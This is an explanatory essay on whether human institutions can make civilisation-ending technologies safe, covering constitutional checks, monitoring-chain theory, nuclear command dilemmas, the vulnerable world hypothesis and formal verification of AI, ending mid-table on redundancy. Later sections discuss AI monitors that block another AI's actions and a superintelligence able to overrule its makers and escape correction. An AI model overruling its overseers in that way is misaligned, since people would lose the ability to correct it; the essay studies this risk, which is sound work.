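# Human imperfection and the limits of security in governing technologies that could end civilisation

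## What the claim says, and the terms needed to judge it

Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence are among the few technologies that could, on some accounts, end civilisation or the human species. Governments, companies and international bodies try to control them through institutional design, meaning the rules, roles, checks and incentives by which people govern a technology. Fallible people fill every role, from technician to head of government. Many writers on existential risk conclude that governance can make outcomes more or less secure but cannot guarantee safety.

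A guarantee is an arrangement that makes a catastrophe impossible, rather than merely unlikely. Suppose a laboratory keeps a dangerous virus in a freezer, and a rule forbids anyone to open it alone. Theft becomes rarer, because a thief now needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague, but it can still happen. If the laboratory must instead destroy its stock, and does so, nobody can steal the virus from that freezer. This is about as close as a rule comes to a guarantee, but it covers only one freezer. Another laboratory may hold the same virus or make it again, and the only safeguard against that is people following rules.

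The claim concerns existential risks, which *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014) defines as those that threaten humanity's premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Most disasters fall outside this definition, including terrible ones from which humanity would recover. Nobody has observed a technology cause an existential catastrophe, so all the evidence about how institutions might prevent one comes from smaller events or from reasoning.

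### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that no institution can make these technologies safe may mean any of the following:

- No design brings the risk to exactly zero.
- No design brings the risk low enough for people to stop worrying about it.
- The proper aim is therefore to make outcomes more or less secure.

It is nearly trivial that no design reduces risk to exactly zero, since the same is true of bridges and aspirin. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) defines existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. The hazard is the outside source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness within human systems, and exposure is the contact between the two. The product is zero only if one of the factors is zero. Better institutions reduce vulnerability, but nobody knows how to eliminate human weakness. Removing the hazard, as with the empty freezer, would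 bring the risk to zero, but keeping it there would depend on the people who must prevent the hazard from returning.

People reasonably live with risks above zero, including the risk of extinction by natural causes. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Beckstead and Ord reason that if nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, the chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500)^2,000, which is under 2 per cent. The true risk is therefore probably smaller, though the inference is weakened because only a species that survived could make it. Hardly anyone thinks a risk of this size makes ordinary life intolerable, even though nobody has a guarantee against it.

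The substantive claim is therefore that no design brings the risk low enough. Testing it requires a threshold for acceptable risk, and there is no agreed one. *Nuclear Power as a Public Issue*, an article on reactor risk, treats the lack of an answer to "how safe is safe enough?" as a major obstacle to judging whether nuclear power is acceptable. Setting a threshold is even harder for existential risk because, as Beckstead and Ord point out, the stakes are so large that even an extremely small chance can carry an unacceptable expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance each year of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year. Anyone who also counts the generations that would never be born will set the threshold much lower. If the loss is treated as infinite, no threshold above zero is acceptable, and the claim about worrying becomes the same as the trivial one.

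Once somebody names a line, though, it is a question of fact whether any design pushes the hazard rate below that line and keeps it there. The hazard rate is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given period, provided it has not happened before. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential security" for the condition people would like to reach, in which existential risk is low and stays low. The answer could differ between weapons and viruses, or between one country and another. Human imperfection doesn't settle it in advance, because imperfect people run some dangerous things very well.

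The "therefore" in front of the claim about aims depends on an unstated premise, because the absence of a guarantee does not by itself imply anything about what to do. A person could accept every fact about human weakness and conclude that nobody should build the technology, or that the burdens of further safeguards outweigh their benefits. The conclusion "make it more secure" follows only if partial reductions in risk are worth the burdens they impose, and if having the technology under imperfect control is either better than not having it or impossible to avoid. Beckstead and Ord adopt a premise of this sort when they recommend realising the gains from new technologies while keeping existential risks to an absolute minimum. An abolitionist can reject that premise without disputing any of their evidence.

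Liu and colleagues also warn that a simple technical fix can tempt policymakers to adopt it as a symbolic step, feel safe and leave the costlier reforms alone. A measure that lowers one risk may then leave total risk about the same, or even raise it. Any claim that a measure makes us "more secure" therefore needs checking, and counting safeguards is a poor way to check it.

### Who can fail, and in what way

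A level of authority is a position in the decision-making chain. The levels below range from the person at the controls to intergovernmental bodies. The failures are simple, invented examples.

| Level of authority | What people decide there | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether and how to carry out the next step | A tired laboratory worker leaves a valve open |
| Commander or manager | Whether to carry on or stop | A manager hears of a fault and keeps the plant running to meet a deadline |
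| Organisation | What to reward and what to report | A company pays bonuses for speed, and its staff stop reporting faults |
| Regulator | Whether an organisation may proceed | An agency with no experts of its own accepts a company's test results unread |
| Head of government | Whether to use the technology or permit it | A drunken leader orders an attack on the strength of a false alarm |
| International body | What all states must do | Member states cannot agree, and nobody responds to a breach of a treaty |

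"Human imperfection" covers five things. An error is an honest mistake by someone trying to do the job properly. Beckstead and Ord recount that in 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, a disease that normally doesn't kill mice, and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 per cent, even among mice immune to the original strain. Negligence is a failure to take care when the person knew, or should have known, that the task required it. Malice is the wish to do harm. Incapacity is being unable to judge because of illness, drink, exhaustion or long isolation. Bad incentives can lead people with none of these faults to produce a dangerous result together, because each does what the job rewards.

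These distinctions matter because a remedy for one kind of failure can make another worse. Training reduces errors but also makes a malicious operator more capable. Secrecy keeps a design from saboteurs, but also from outside colleagues who would have spotted its mistakes. Inspection catches negligence on the factory floor but can do little if the inspector's career depends on a clean report.

Towards the top of the ladder, bad incentives probably deserve more attention than they get, and they can cause failures even when ministers are competent and well-meaning. Beckstead and Ord describe reducing existential risk as a global public good, because everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. Even a large country that serves its own citizens faithfully may therefore spend too little on it. Regulation burdens regulators and a few industries, while its benefits are thinly spread and mostly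 invisible, and many of the people who would benefit are not yet born.

Liu and colleagues instead sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Ontological vulnerabilities exist because of what human beings are or where they live. Passive ones exist because nobody acted, active ones because somebody did too little or the wrong thing, and intentional ones because somebody created the weakness on purpose. These categories match the list of human failures only loosely. For example, a state that keeps missiles ready for quick launch creates a weakness on purpose but may sincerely want no war. The scheme does show how much danger arises without anyone acting, which a search for culprits tends to miss.

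A common-cause failure is one fault or condition that defeats several safeguards at once. If an operator, a commander and a president all rely on the same faulty radar, their three judgments give much less protection than three independent ones would.

### An older argument about bad rulers

Political writers worried about untrustworthy officials long before nuclear weapons existed. In *Of the Independency of Parliament*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a constitution should assume every man is a knave, motivated only by private interest, and make that interest serve the public. Otherwise people are protected only by their rulers' good will, which Hume considered no security at all. The National Constitution Center's introduction to the essay dates it to 1741 and traces Alexander Hamilton's use of the maxim to it.

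Hume admitted that the maxim is "false in fact", since most people are not knaves. He defended it by pointing to how people behave in groups. Honour restrains a man who acts alone, but among his own party he can count on approval for whatever helps the party. Voting makes this worse, because if self-interest moves only the majority, the whole assembly acts as if it had no honest member. This argument is a problem for anyone who expects a committee to be safer than its members. Hume had a different worry about power held by one person. Kings and ministers vary in ambition, capacity and courage, so a degree of power that is too great for one may be too little for the next, and no constitution can fix the right amount in advance.

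*The Federalist No. 51*, a newspaper essay of February 1788 defending the proposed American constitution, took up the same problem. Hamilton and James Madison both claimed it, and the internal evidence favours Madison. If men were angels, he wrote, they would need no government; since they are not, the constitution must add "auxiliary precautions" to the voters' control of their rulers. Each branch of government gets the means and the motive to resist the others, so that ambition counteracts ambition. Madison was careful about how much this would achieve. Dividing society into many interests would make an unjust majority "very improbable, if not impracticable", and the "degree of security" would depend on how many interests there were. He also noticed that a safeguard such as an absolute veto can fail in two ways, since an executive might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions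 and might abuse it on extraordinary ones.

The device works better against ambition than against honest mistakes, because two jealous rivals can both believe the same false report. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, widened the problem to include incompetence. *Who Should Decide?* (2010), a short commentary, places the argument in chapter 7 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, where Popper attacks Plato's question of who should rule. Because wise and good governments are hard to find, Popper asked how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage", as quoted in the United States Studies Centre's *The writer who warned against rising authoritarianism*.

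Popper (1988), in *The open society and its enemies revisited*, called it "hard, if not impossible" to construct a constitution that safeguards against mistakes. But a constitution can let a majority dismiss the government without bloodshed. He claimed only that nobody had yet invented a better procedure, not that majorities are usually right.

Alvin Weinberg, the physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, applied the question to a technology in a 1971 lecture on social institutions and nuclear energy, which *Science* published in 1972. *社会制度と原子力(その2)* (Weinberg, 1996), the Japanese translation of a sequel, restates the bargain he described there. Nuclear engineers offer society an almost inexhaustible source of energy, and in return they ask for constant vigilance and for unfamiliar kinds of institutions that last indefinitely. These institutions have to outlive states,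 which is a much heavier demand than Popper's requirement that a constitution survive one term of a bad ruler. Weinberg was considering the dangers of reactors and their waste, which fall well short of human extinction.

One reply is to design technology that depends less on people. Advocates of the molten-salt reactor, which Oak Ridge itself developed, say that it goes a long way towards ending Weinberg's bargain. *Beyond the Technological Fix*, a report on nuclear energy, argues more cautiously that better technology can certainly reduce the side effects, but that a permanent institutional infrastructure "will probably also be required", and that confining reactors to a few large sites might be a first step towards it. The reply applies unevenly to other technologies. An engineer can design a reactor to shut itself down, but a weapon has to work when somebody wants to use it, and that person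 may be the problem.

### When the first disaster may be the last

Popper's remedy comes after the harm. Voters experience the results of a government and then vote it out. Much of ordinary safety improves in the same way. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the regulator changes the rule. Both processes tolerate human weakness because people get another chance after a mistake.

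Because an existential catastrophe would leave no second chance, Beckstead and Ord conclude that governments cannot rely on trial and error to prevent one, and must investigate threats and prepare responses while both remain highly uncertain. They acknowledge that precautions against something that has never happened are bound to be speculative, which makes agreement hard to reach.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known opposing case in *Searching for Safety* (1988), arguing that societies become safer by learning from error. A society that permits nothing until it knows the outcome will try very little and keep suffering from hazards that new trials might have reduced. His argument is persuasive where errors stay small, but it does not help with an error from which society cannot recover.

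Smaller errors may come before a final one, however, so the contrast is less stark than it looks. Institutions can learn from accidents that stop short of catastrophe and from near misses, events that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. People often disagree about how close a near miss came, and they can learn the wrong lesson from it. After the same event, some may conclude that the system nearly failed and others that it worked. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because nothing has yet gone wrong. Finding out whether organisations draw the useful lesson often enough requires studying them.

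### What it would take to show that no design works

"No design" is a universal negative, so it covers every arrangement that people have tried and every one that nobody has thought of yet. A list of failures, however long, covers only the designs on the list. A theoretical argument can cover designs that do not exist, but only as far as its assumptions hold. Calculations can show how safeguards combine, using estimated failure rates. Case histories record what officials did under pressure, though historians see only the cases that secrecy and chance allow. Counts of laboratory infections provide real frequencies for events far smaller than extinction. Experiments can isolate one weakness in how people decide, usually with little at stake for the participants.

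Judging the claim also requires evidence of success. A high-reliability organisation runs a hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than its complexity would suggest. Such organisations are evidence against the view that human weakness makes disaster routine. The sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the normal accident, in which failures interact in unforeseen ways in a complex, tightly coupled system, supports a more pessimistic view.

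In principle, a single safe enough design would refute the claim that none exists, but in practice a record without catastrophes cannot establish that a design is safe enough. If the chance of nuclear war were 3.7 per cent a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of eighty years without one. Showing from the record alone, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, that a design's hazard rate is below one in a million a year would take about three million years without a catastrophe. People who believe they have a safe design therefore need theory, component tests and studies of smaller failures as much as people who say there cannot be one.

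## Arguments from theory: overseers who can also fail

The simplest theoretical case against a guarantee needs no data about accidents, and it applies even to designs that nobody has tried:

1. A person who controls a dangerous technology may fail, whether through error, malice or some other weakness.
2. An institution therefore appoints an overseer who can stop that person.
3. The overseer is a person too, and may fail in the same ways.
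4. So the overseer needs an overseer, who needs another.
5. Either the chain never ends, which no institution can afford, or it ends with somebody whom nobody oversees.

The best-known form of this regress is the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards, from a satire about husbands who set guards over their wives. In his Nobel prize lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) contrasted Juvenal with Plato, whose *Republic* has a character who finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

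If every overseer is a fallible person and only an overseer can stop a failure, the argument rules out a guarantee of safety. It doesn't show how often the last overseer fails. A disaster also requires the people lower down to fail, and how often that happens depends on whether a single cause can make them all fail.

### Guards in a circle

Hurwicz arranged the chain of guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three people are enough for everyone to be watched. He stated that this works only if watching the guards makes them honest, which is a large part of what the regress puts in doubt.

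He had other ways to stop the regress. Some rules need no guard because a device enforces them, such as the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some guardians, whom he called intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or standing to discourage it in others. Voters can act as the top level of the chain and dismiss supervisors who tolerate corrupt officials. Ambition also helps. He described senior judicial officials who advanced their careers by breaking up a bribery ring with a sting operation. He concluded only that enforcement is not always impossible, and gave Prohibition as a case where it failed.

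Hurwicz also warned that economists sometimes call an arrangement self-enforcing after showing only that nobody gains by changing course alone under a given set of rules. The rules list only legal moves, so this does not show that nobody would gain by breaking them. Two inspectors may have no reason to lie to each other on their official forms, for example, but one could still burgle the other's office.

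Even a legal arrangement is hard to get right, because an overseer's work is mostly invisible. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob will make that report without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed that Ann secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. Bob then has to count to know which report will earn his wage.

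Suppose counting takes Bob effort worth $1, and Ann tests him by taking money from the till on one night in ten. By the formula in Rahman's main example, she pays him $1.11 for correctly reporting a clean till and $10 for correctly reporting a mismatch. If Bob never counts and always reports a clean till, he earns an average of $1 a night (0.9 × 1.11). Always reporting a mismatch earns him the same (0.1 × 10). If he counts, he is right every night and earns an average of $2, or $1 after subtracting his effort. He therefore does equally well whether or not he counts, and slightly higher payments would make counting the better choice. But the payment for correctly reporting a mismatch rises to $1,000 if Ann tests him on only one night in a thousand, and it grows without limit as tests become rarer.

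Real agencies use versions of this. The US Transportation Security Administration superimposes images of bombs on airport inspectors' screens, and federal investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the US border to test the patrols. The method needs an employer who can afford the rewards and keeps her promises and her secrets. It also fails if the person being checked can tell the monitor the answer, and Rahman conceded that his basic contract is vulnerable to such collusion. Another limit matters more for unfamiliar dangers: Ann can only plant problems she has already thought of, so a monitor with a perfect record on her tests may still miss something new.

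Collusion is also a problem for the circle of guards, since each guard has some indirect hold over his own watcher. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, made this objection and then studied a straight chain, in which each monitor can investigate the one before him at some cost. A monitor who finds wrongdoing can take a bribe to hide it. The guilty party will pay anything up to the punishment he faces, so the monitor must earn more than that for an honest report. But a large reward tempts him to accuse without investigating, so false accusations need heavy punishments too. The reward for exposing a false accusation then has to be larger still, and so on up the chain.

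Suppose an investigation uncovers a real offence half the time and costs a tenth of the largest reward that anyone can pay. By Strulovici's formula, the reward must then grow by at least 5 per cent at each level, so it exceeds that maximum within about 45 levels. Because everyone can foresee this, honest investigation collapses at the first level too. His theorem is that no monitor ever investigates truthfully if rewards have any ceiling, investigations sometimes miss offences, neighbouring monitors can strike bargains, and nobody cares about the truth for its own sake.

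Honest checking can collapse even without bribery if the evidence runs out. Strulovici (2020), in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, gives the example of an athlete who provides two blood samples. The laboratory that tests the last sample can report whatever suits it, because nobody can contradict it. The laboratory that tests the first sample knows this, so it gains nothing by telling the truth either. Having 1,000 samples only delays the problem, because the same reasoning works backwards from the last one. If anyone can repeat the check, as with a mathematical proof, the right rewards can make even selfish checkers honest.

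Only some of the evidence about dangerous technologies can be reproduced. An outsider with a copy of a computer program can rerun a test on it, but nobody can reproduce the moment when a radar crew saw something odd on the screen.

How much these results count against real oversight depends on how many overseers care about the truth. Hurwicz thought that intervenors were "rare, but not non-existent". Unlike the blood-testing laboratory, people who oversee a technology that could kill them also have their own safety as a reason to care, though it is a weak reason for anyone who thinks a single careless check will make no difference. But these schemes, like Madison's rival branches of government, work by shaping motives, so they can still fail when an honest inspector is exhausted or misled.

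### Always and never

Even if every overseer is honest and alert, designers still face a difficulty that the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feaver (2017) explained that governments insist on "always" because an enemy that believes a first strike could disable the arsenal has a powerful reason to strike early in a crisis. But a measure that makes one kind of failure rarer can make the other more common. Specialists call the ability to use the weapons on command positive control, and the ability to prevent any other use negative control (Institute for Security and Technology, 2020).

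A launch code is a simple case. War on the Rocks describes the US version, the permissive action link, as a code that somebody has to enter correctly before the warhead arms. Without a code, a thief or rogue officer who gets the bomb may be able to use it. If only the capital holds the code, the thief can't arm the bomb, but neither can a loyal crew if an attack has destroyed the capital or cut its communications. Giving copies to commanders in the field makes the weapons usable again, but it also adds people who might misuse the code, lose it or fall for a forged order.

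The two-person rule, under which two officers must act together, involves the same trade. Suppose that each officer, working alone, would launch without a valid order once in 1,000 occasions, and would fail to carry out a valid order once in 100. If their failures are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Launch without a valid order | No launch despite a valid order |
|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
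| Both officers must act | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Either officer may act | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. When a launch requires a second person's agreement, the chance of a wrongful launch becomes the product of two small chances, but a rightful launch can fail in a second way. A government that fears a deranged launch officer will choose the middle row, while one that fears a surprise attack will lean towards the bottom row. War on the Rocks notes that nuclear-armed states have moved back and forth between tight central control and delegation.

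People's reactions to a safeguard make its effect harder to calculate. Feaver described a "paradox of control": the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to invent work-arounds, which the commanders may not know about or understand. If a code takes too long to fetch, for example, somebody will write it on a piece of paper. For this reason, Feaver ranked the human element above the rules, and the rules above the hardware.

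Some safeguards reduce one risk without increasing the other. US warheads have sensors that prevent detonation unless the weapon has gone through the sequence of spin, gravity and altitude expected in an intended use. These sensors stop an accidentally dropped bomb from exploding while barely hindering a deliberate attack. Feaver also favoured investments that give a president more time to decide, and he said that earlier leaders had improved the system without worsening the dilemma. The dilemma arises once such improvements run out. It is also less severe for technologies other than weapons. If the lock on a virus freezer jams, a laboratory loses a week's work, so its managers can relax the "always" requirement considerably.

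In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, as CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* explains. This addresses the worry about entrusting the decision to thousands of officers, but the president can also fail. The Arms Control Association values this arrangement for taking the decision out of the military's hands, but wants major changes to constrain a president who would strike first without apparent cause, and to protect one whom others might rush into retaliating.

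### One authority over everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered concentration on a far larger scale. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn balls that are beneficial or at least not catastrophic, but the urn may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) presents Bostrom's hypothesis as a modern successor to Bertrand Russell's call for a world government with a monopoly on military force. Russell thought that equality, a stable population and individual freedom could be built on such a government.

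Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes the three features of that condition. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly all serious crimes. Second, there is no reliable way to solve global problems when national security is at stake. Third, people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

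The argument is most persuasive in Bostrom's thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons. The first atomic bombs cost more than $20 billion in today's money, but nobody knew beforehand that they would have to be so expensive. Bostrom imagines that anybody could make one cheaply at home. If only one person in 100 million wanted to use it to bring down civilisation, that would be 80 people. The threat of punishment does not deter someone who is willing to die, and one lax country would give all 80 a place to work. Bostrom therefore concluded that a vulnerable world would need extremely effective preventive policing within states and strong global governance between them. In his extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" that "freedom officers" monitor. He did not claim that the world is vulnerable, and Sundaram notes that Bostrom conceded such a system might not be desirable, all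 things considered.

If the police have a 99 per cent chance of catching each of the same 80 plotters, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, they must miss only about one plotter in 8,000. If they also wrongly flag one innocent person in every thousand, they will flag eight million people worldwide. Preventive policing therefore has its own always/never dilemma, because a more suspicious force misses fewer plotters but harasses more innocent people.

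Opponents focus on the overseer at the top. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Lerner (2018) argues that separate states are less likely to threaten humanity's future than a global sovereign with modern technology and a crusading faith in its mission to save mankind. In a world of many states, citizens under a bad government may be able to flee or find allies abroad, which they could not do under a global authority. The regress of overseers also becomes harder to stop, because voters and officials need some freedom from a government to dismiss or expose it, and total surveillance lets a corrupt authority find them first. A permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity survived.

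Nielsen shares the fear of Big Brother but thinks designers have barely explored the alternatives. He proposes "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while very strongly protecting liberty and privacy. By "provably" he doesn't mean a mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for a claim about the real world. Past surveillance agencies mostly worked without outside oversight, competition or a division of tasks among people with different motives, so he sees obvious room for improvement. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and others have done with what they know about individuals. That is some evidence that watchers can behave well, but those companies face courts, customers and rivals, and a global authority might face none of these.

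### Many authorities

The case for dispersing authority starts with the fact that governments make mistakes. If a world government adopts a bad policy, the policy applies everywhere, whereas separate states can try different policies and copy what works. Lerner adds that states have clearer lines of political accountability than loose global bodies. He also warns that centralising can lead to groupthink, and he counts redundancy as a benefit of dispersing authority. If several countries each try to deflect an asteroid, for example, only one has to succeed.

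Sundaram extends dispersal down to the funders, professional bodies, laboratories and individual scientists who shape a technology long before a regulator sees it. Her main example is genetic engineering in the 1970s. Researchers who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms worried about the consequences, and the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked others to defer some experiments before anyone had been harmed. As far as anyone can tell, scientists kept to the moratorium until 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Its recommendations became the basis for American regulation and, broadly, for regulation elsewhere.

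So people did hold back from something they wanted to do, without a global police force over them. But the case was easy in some respects. The relevant scientists were few enough to fit into one conference centre. Berg acknowledged that they would have to postpone, or possibly abandon, some worthwhile experiments, but the request covered only part of their work. About 150 molecular biologists and one bioethicist attended. The organisers left biological warfare off the agenda, and a voluntary pause among colleagues shows little about restraining someone who wants to do harm.

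Honest disagreement is enough to cause harm when many people can act alone. Suppose ten laboratories consider the same dangerous experiment, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent. The outcome depends on the most optimistic laboratory, a problem that Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. Markets offer little protection because, as Sundaram points out, no insurer could pay out after human extinction.

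"Dispersed authority" can mean that each party may act alone, which makes dangerous actions more likely, or that each may stop the others, which makes paralysis more likely. If all ten laboratories had to agree before anyone ran the experiment, the chance of a wrongful go-ahead would fall to one in ten billion, but a single timid laboratory could permanently block useful research. The asteroid example supports Lerner because one success saves everyone, but an engineered pathogen is a bad case for Lerner because one failure may expose everyone. Defenders of separate states then have to explain how careful states will restrain careless ones without building something much like the authority these defenders oppose.

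### Proof in place of judgment

If people are the weak part, an institution might try to rely on them less. David Dalrymple and colleagues propose one way to do this for AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their design, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification within the model, or that the chance of a violation stays below a stated bound.

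The case for relying on proofs is strong. A tester tries a finite number of situations and hopes that the rest are similar, whereas a proof covers every situation in the model, including those no tester would have thought of. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical, so people could let an AI they don't trust write the proof and rely on a small, simple program to check it. Proofs also avoid the problem of evidence that runs out, since anybody can check one again. Strulovici used proof checking as an example of a task that selfish people can do honestly. Some supporters think proofs are necessary. Nielsen cites a 2023 paper in which Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro call provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI means artificial intelligence that can match people at most kinds of mental work.

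What a proof establishes, however, is a conditional: if the world behaves as the model describes, then the system meets the specification. Take the laboratory freezer with the dangerous virus, and suppose that engineers have proved that its electronic lock never opens unless two authorised badges touch the reader within ten seconds. People still have to get several other things right:

| What people must get right | How the thief gets the virus anyway |
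|---|---|
| The model | The engineers assumed that every badge is genuine, and the thief has copied two |
| The specification | The engineers wanted two people but wrote "two badges", and a guard borrows a colleague's |
| The match between proof and product | A technician installs newer software that nobody has verified |
| The checker | A bug in the checking program lets a faulty proof pass |
| The coverage | The thief goes to another laboratory, which never bought the lock |

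A very low upper bound on risk within a model can therefore create false confidence. If engineers prove that the chance of a break-in is below one in a billion, but there is a one in a hundred chance that they have overlooked the thief's method, the possible oversight matters far more.

Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong. He argued that proofs are about symbols and support conclusions about the physical world only as far as the symbols match it. In his view, the threats people fear most involve systems, such as the human body, that nobody can model in nearly enough detail. A proof would also need precise data about starting conditions, and that data is just as hard to obtain. He doubted that progress in AI would remove these obstacles soon enough to help.

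Defenders can answer part of this objection, because Dalrymple and colleagues require only a model detailed enough for the task, not a complete model of the world. An engineer who cannot predict what a thief will do can assume the worst and model a thief who can do anything physically possible. This works best where the task is narrow and the physics is familiar, as with a lock. It helps much less with a general assistant that advises millions of people, because the harm may come from what those people do next.

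Later work replaces proof with estimates of risk. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the 2024 paper, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. It could estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm, and block the action if the estimate is too high. Nobody would have to prove that harm cannot happen, but safety would no longer be guaranteed. People would also still have to define harm, choose the threshold and, perhaps hardest of all, get everyone to use the system. Nielsen thinks provably safe AI works only if good actors build the most powerful systems, since a proof about one company's system does not restrain another's.

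Some people who work on AI hope that a superintelligence, a system that far surpasses human abilities, could be a lasting solution if its builders can align it, meaning make it reliably pursue what people want. They think human institutions can only buy time. An aligned superintelligence would never be drunk or tired, and it might foresee dangers that any committee would miss. It might even leave existing governments in place and step in only to prevent a catastrophe. If it worked, it would be a counterexample to the claim that no design brings the risk low enough. It would also replace a danger that people face every year with one they face once, when they build it.

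On that single occasion, though, the builders would have to make the system correctly, know that they had done so, and decide whose wishes it would serve, perhaps while racing a competitor. If they got it wrong, they might be unable to correct the mistake, because a system strong enough to overrule every reckless government could also overrule its makers. All the objections to a single global authority apply here too.

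People introduce risks, but they also have opportunities to reduce them, which are lost when people are removed. Feaver told the senators that for decades engineers could have built a nuclear launch system with no human beings in the sequence, and that every generation of leaders had understood that this would be extremely foolhardy. He left open whether the officers who received a launch order would recognise an illegal one, but a machine that simply carries out authenticated orders would carry out an illegal order if it was authenticated.

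### How much risk an impossibility result leaves

These impossibility arguments depend on their assumptions, and none of them gives a failure rate. Strulovici's monitors never investigate honestly because he assumed that they have no ethical motives. Anyone applying the theorem to a real inspectorate has to find out empirically how many of its inspectors have such motives. Similarly, the always/never dilemma implies that a government cannot perfect both sides at once, but it is consistent with a wrongful launch every ten years or every ten million years.

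The vulnerable world hypothesis is even harder to turn into a probability, because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to split carbon dioxide and burn with the oxygen released, so a strong spark with a little extra oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows why a long safe history would be poor evidence that the inhabitants were safe, since they would be in danger only once they understood enough to make the spark.

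The political scientist Scott Sagan saw that a real organisation can perform very differently from what theory predicts. In a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he wrote that the American military had been "asked to do the impossible" during the Cold War. Sagan judged that it had been less successful than people thought at the time, but more successful than they should reasonably have expected. The argument that nobody could do the job perfectly would have been just as valid if the military had done far worse.

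## Calculations: what extra safeguards and the passage of time do to risk

Several fallible safeguards can be much more reliable together than any one of them alone, if they fail independently. If n independent safeguards each fail with probability p, and a disaster requires all of them to fail, its probability is pⁿ. For example, if a laboratory protects its virus with a lock, an alarm and a guard, and each independently fails to stop a thief one time in 100, all three fail one time in a million (0.01³).

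Engineers call this redundancy. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a dependable computer out of thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. Redundancy lets engineers claim levels of safety they could never test directly. American regulators expect the safety-critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A thousand copies running side by side would take more than a century to reach a billion hours, so engineers test components for shorter periods and multiply the failure probabilities.

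The multiplication is valid only if the failure of one safeguard doesn't make another more likely to fail. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft had sunk out of the cloud, and the crew landed safely. In 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 was lost after its guidance computer and the identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other, because each had generated a number too large to handle.

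To allow for such cases, let b be the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a common cause which defeats all the safeguards at once. Then

P(all fail) ≈ bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that the safeguards all happen to fail for separate reasons. With p = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the results are:

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5 per cent of failures are shared |
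|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 5.9 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0 in 10,000 |
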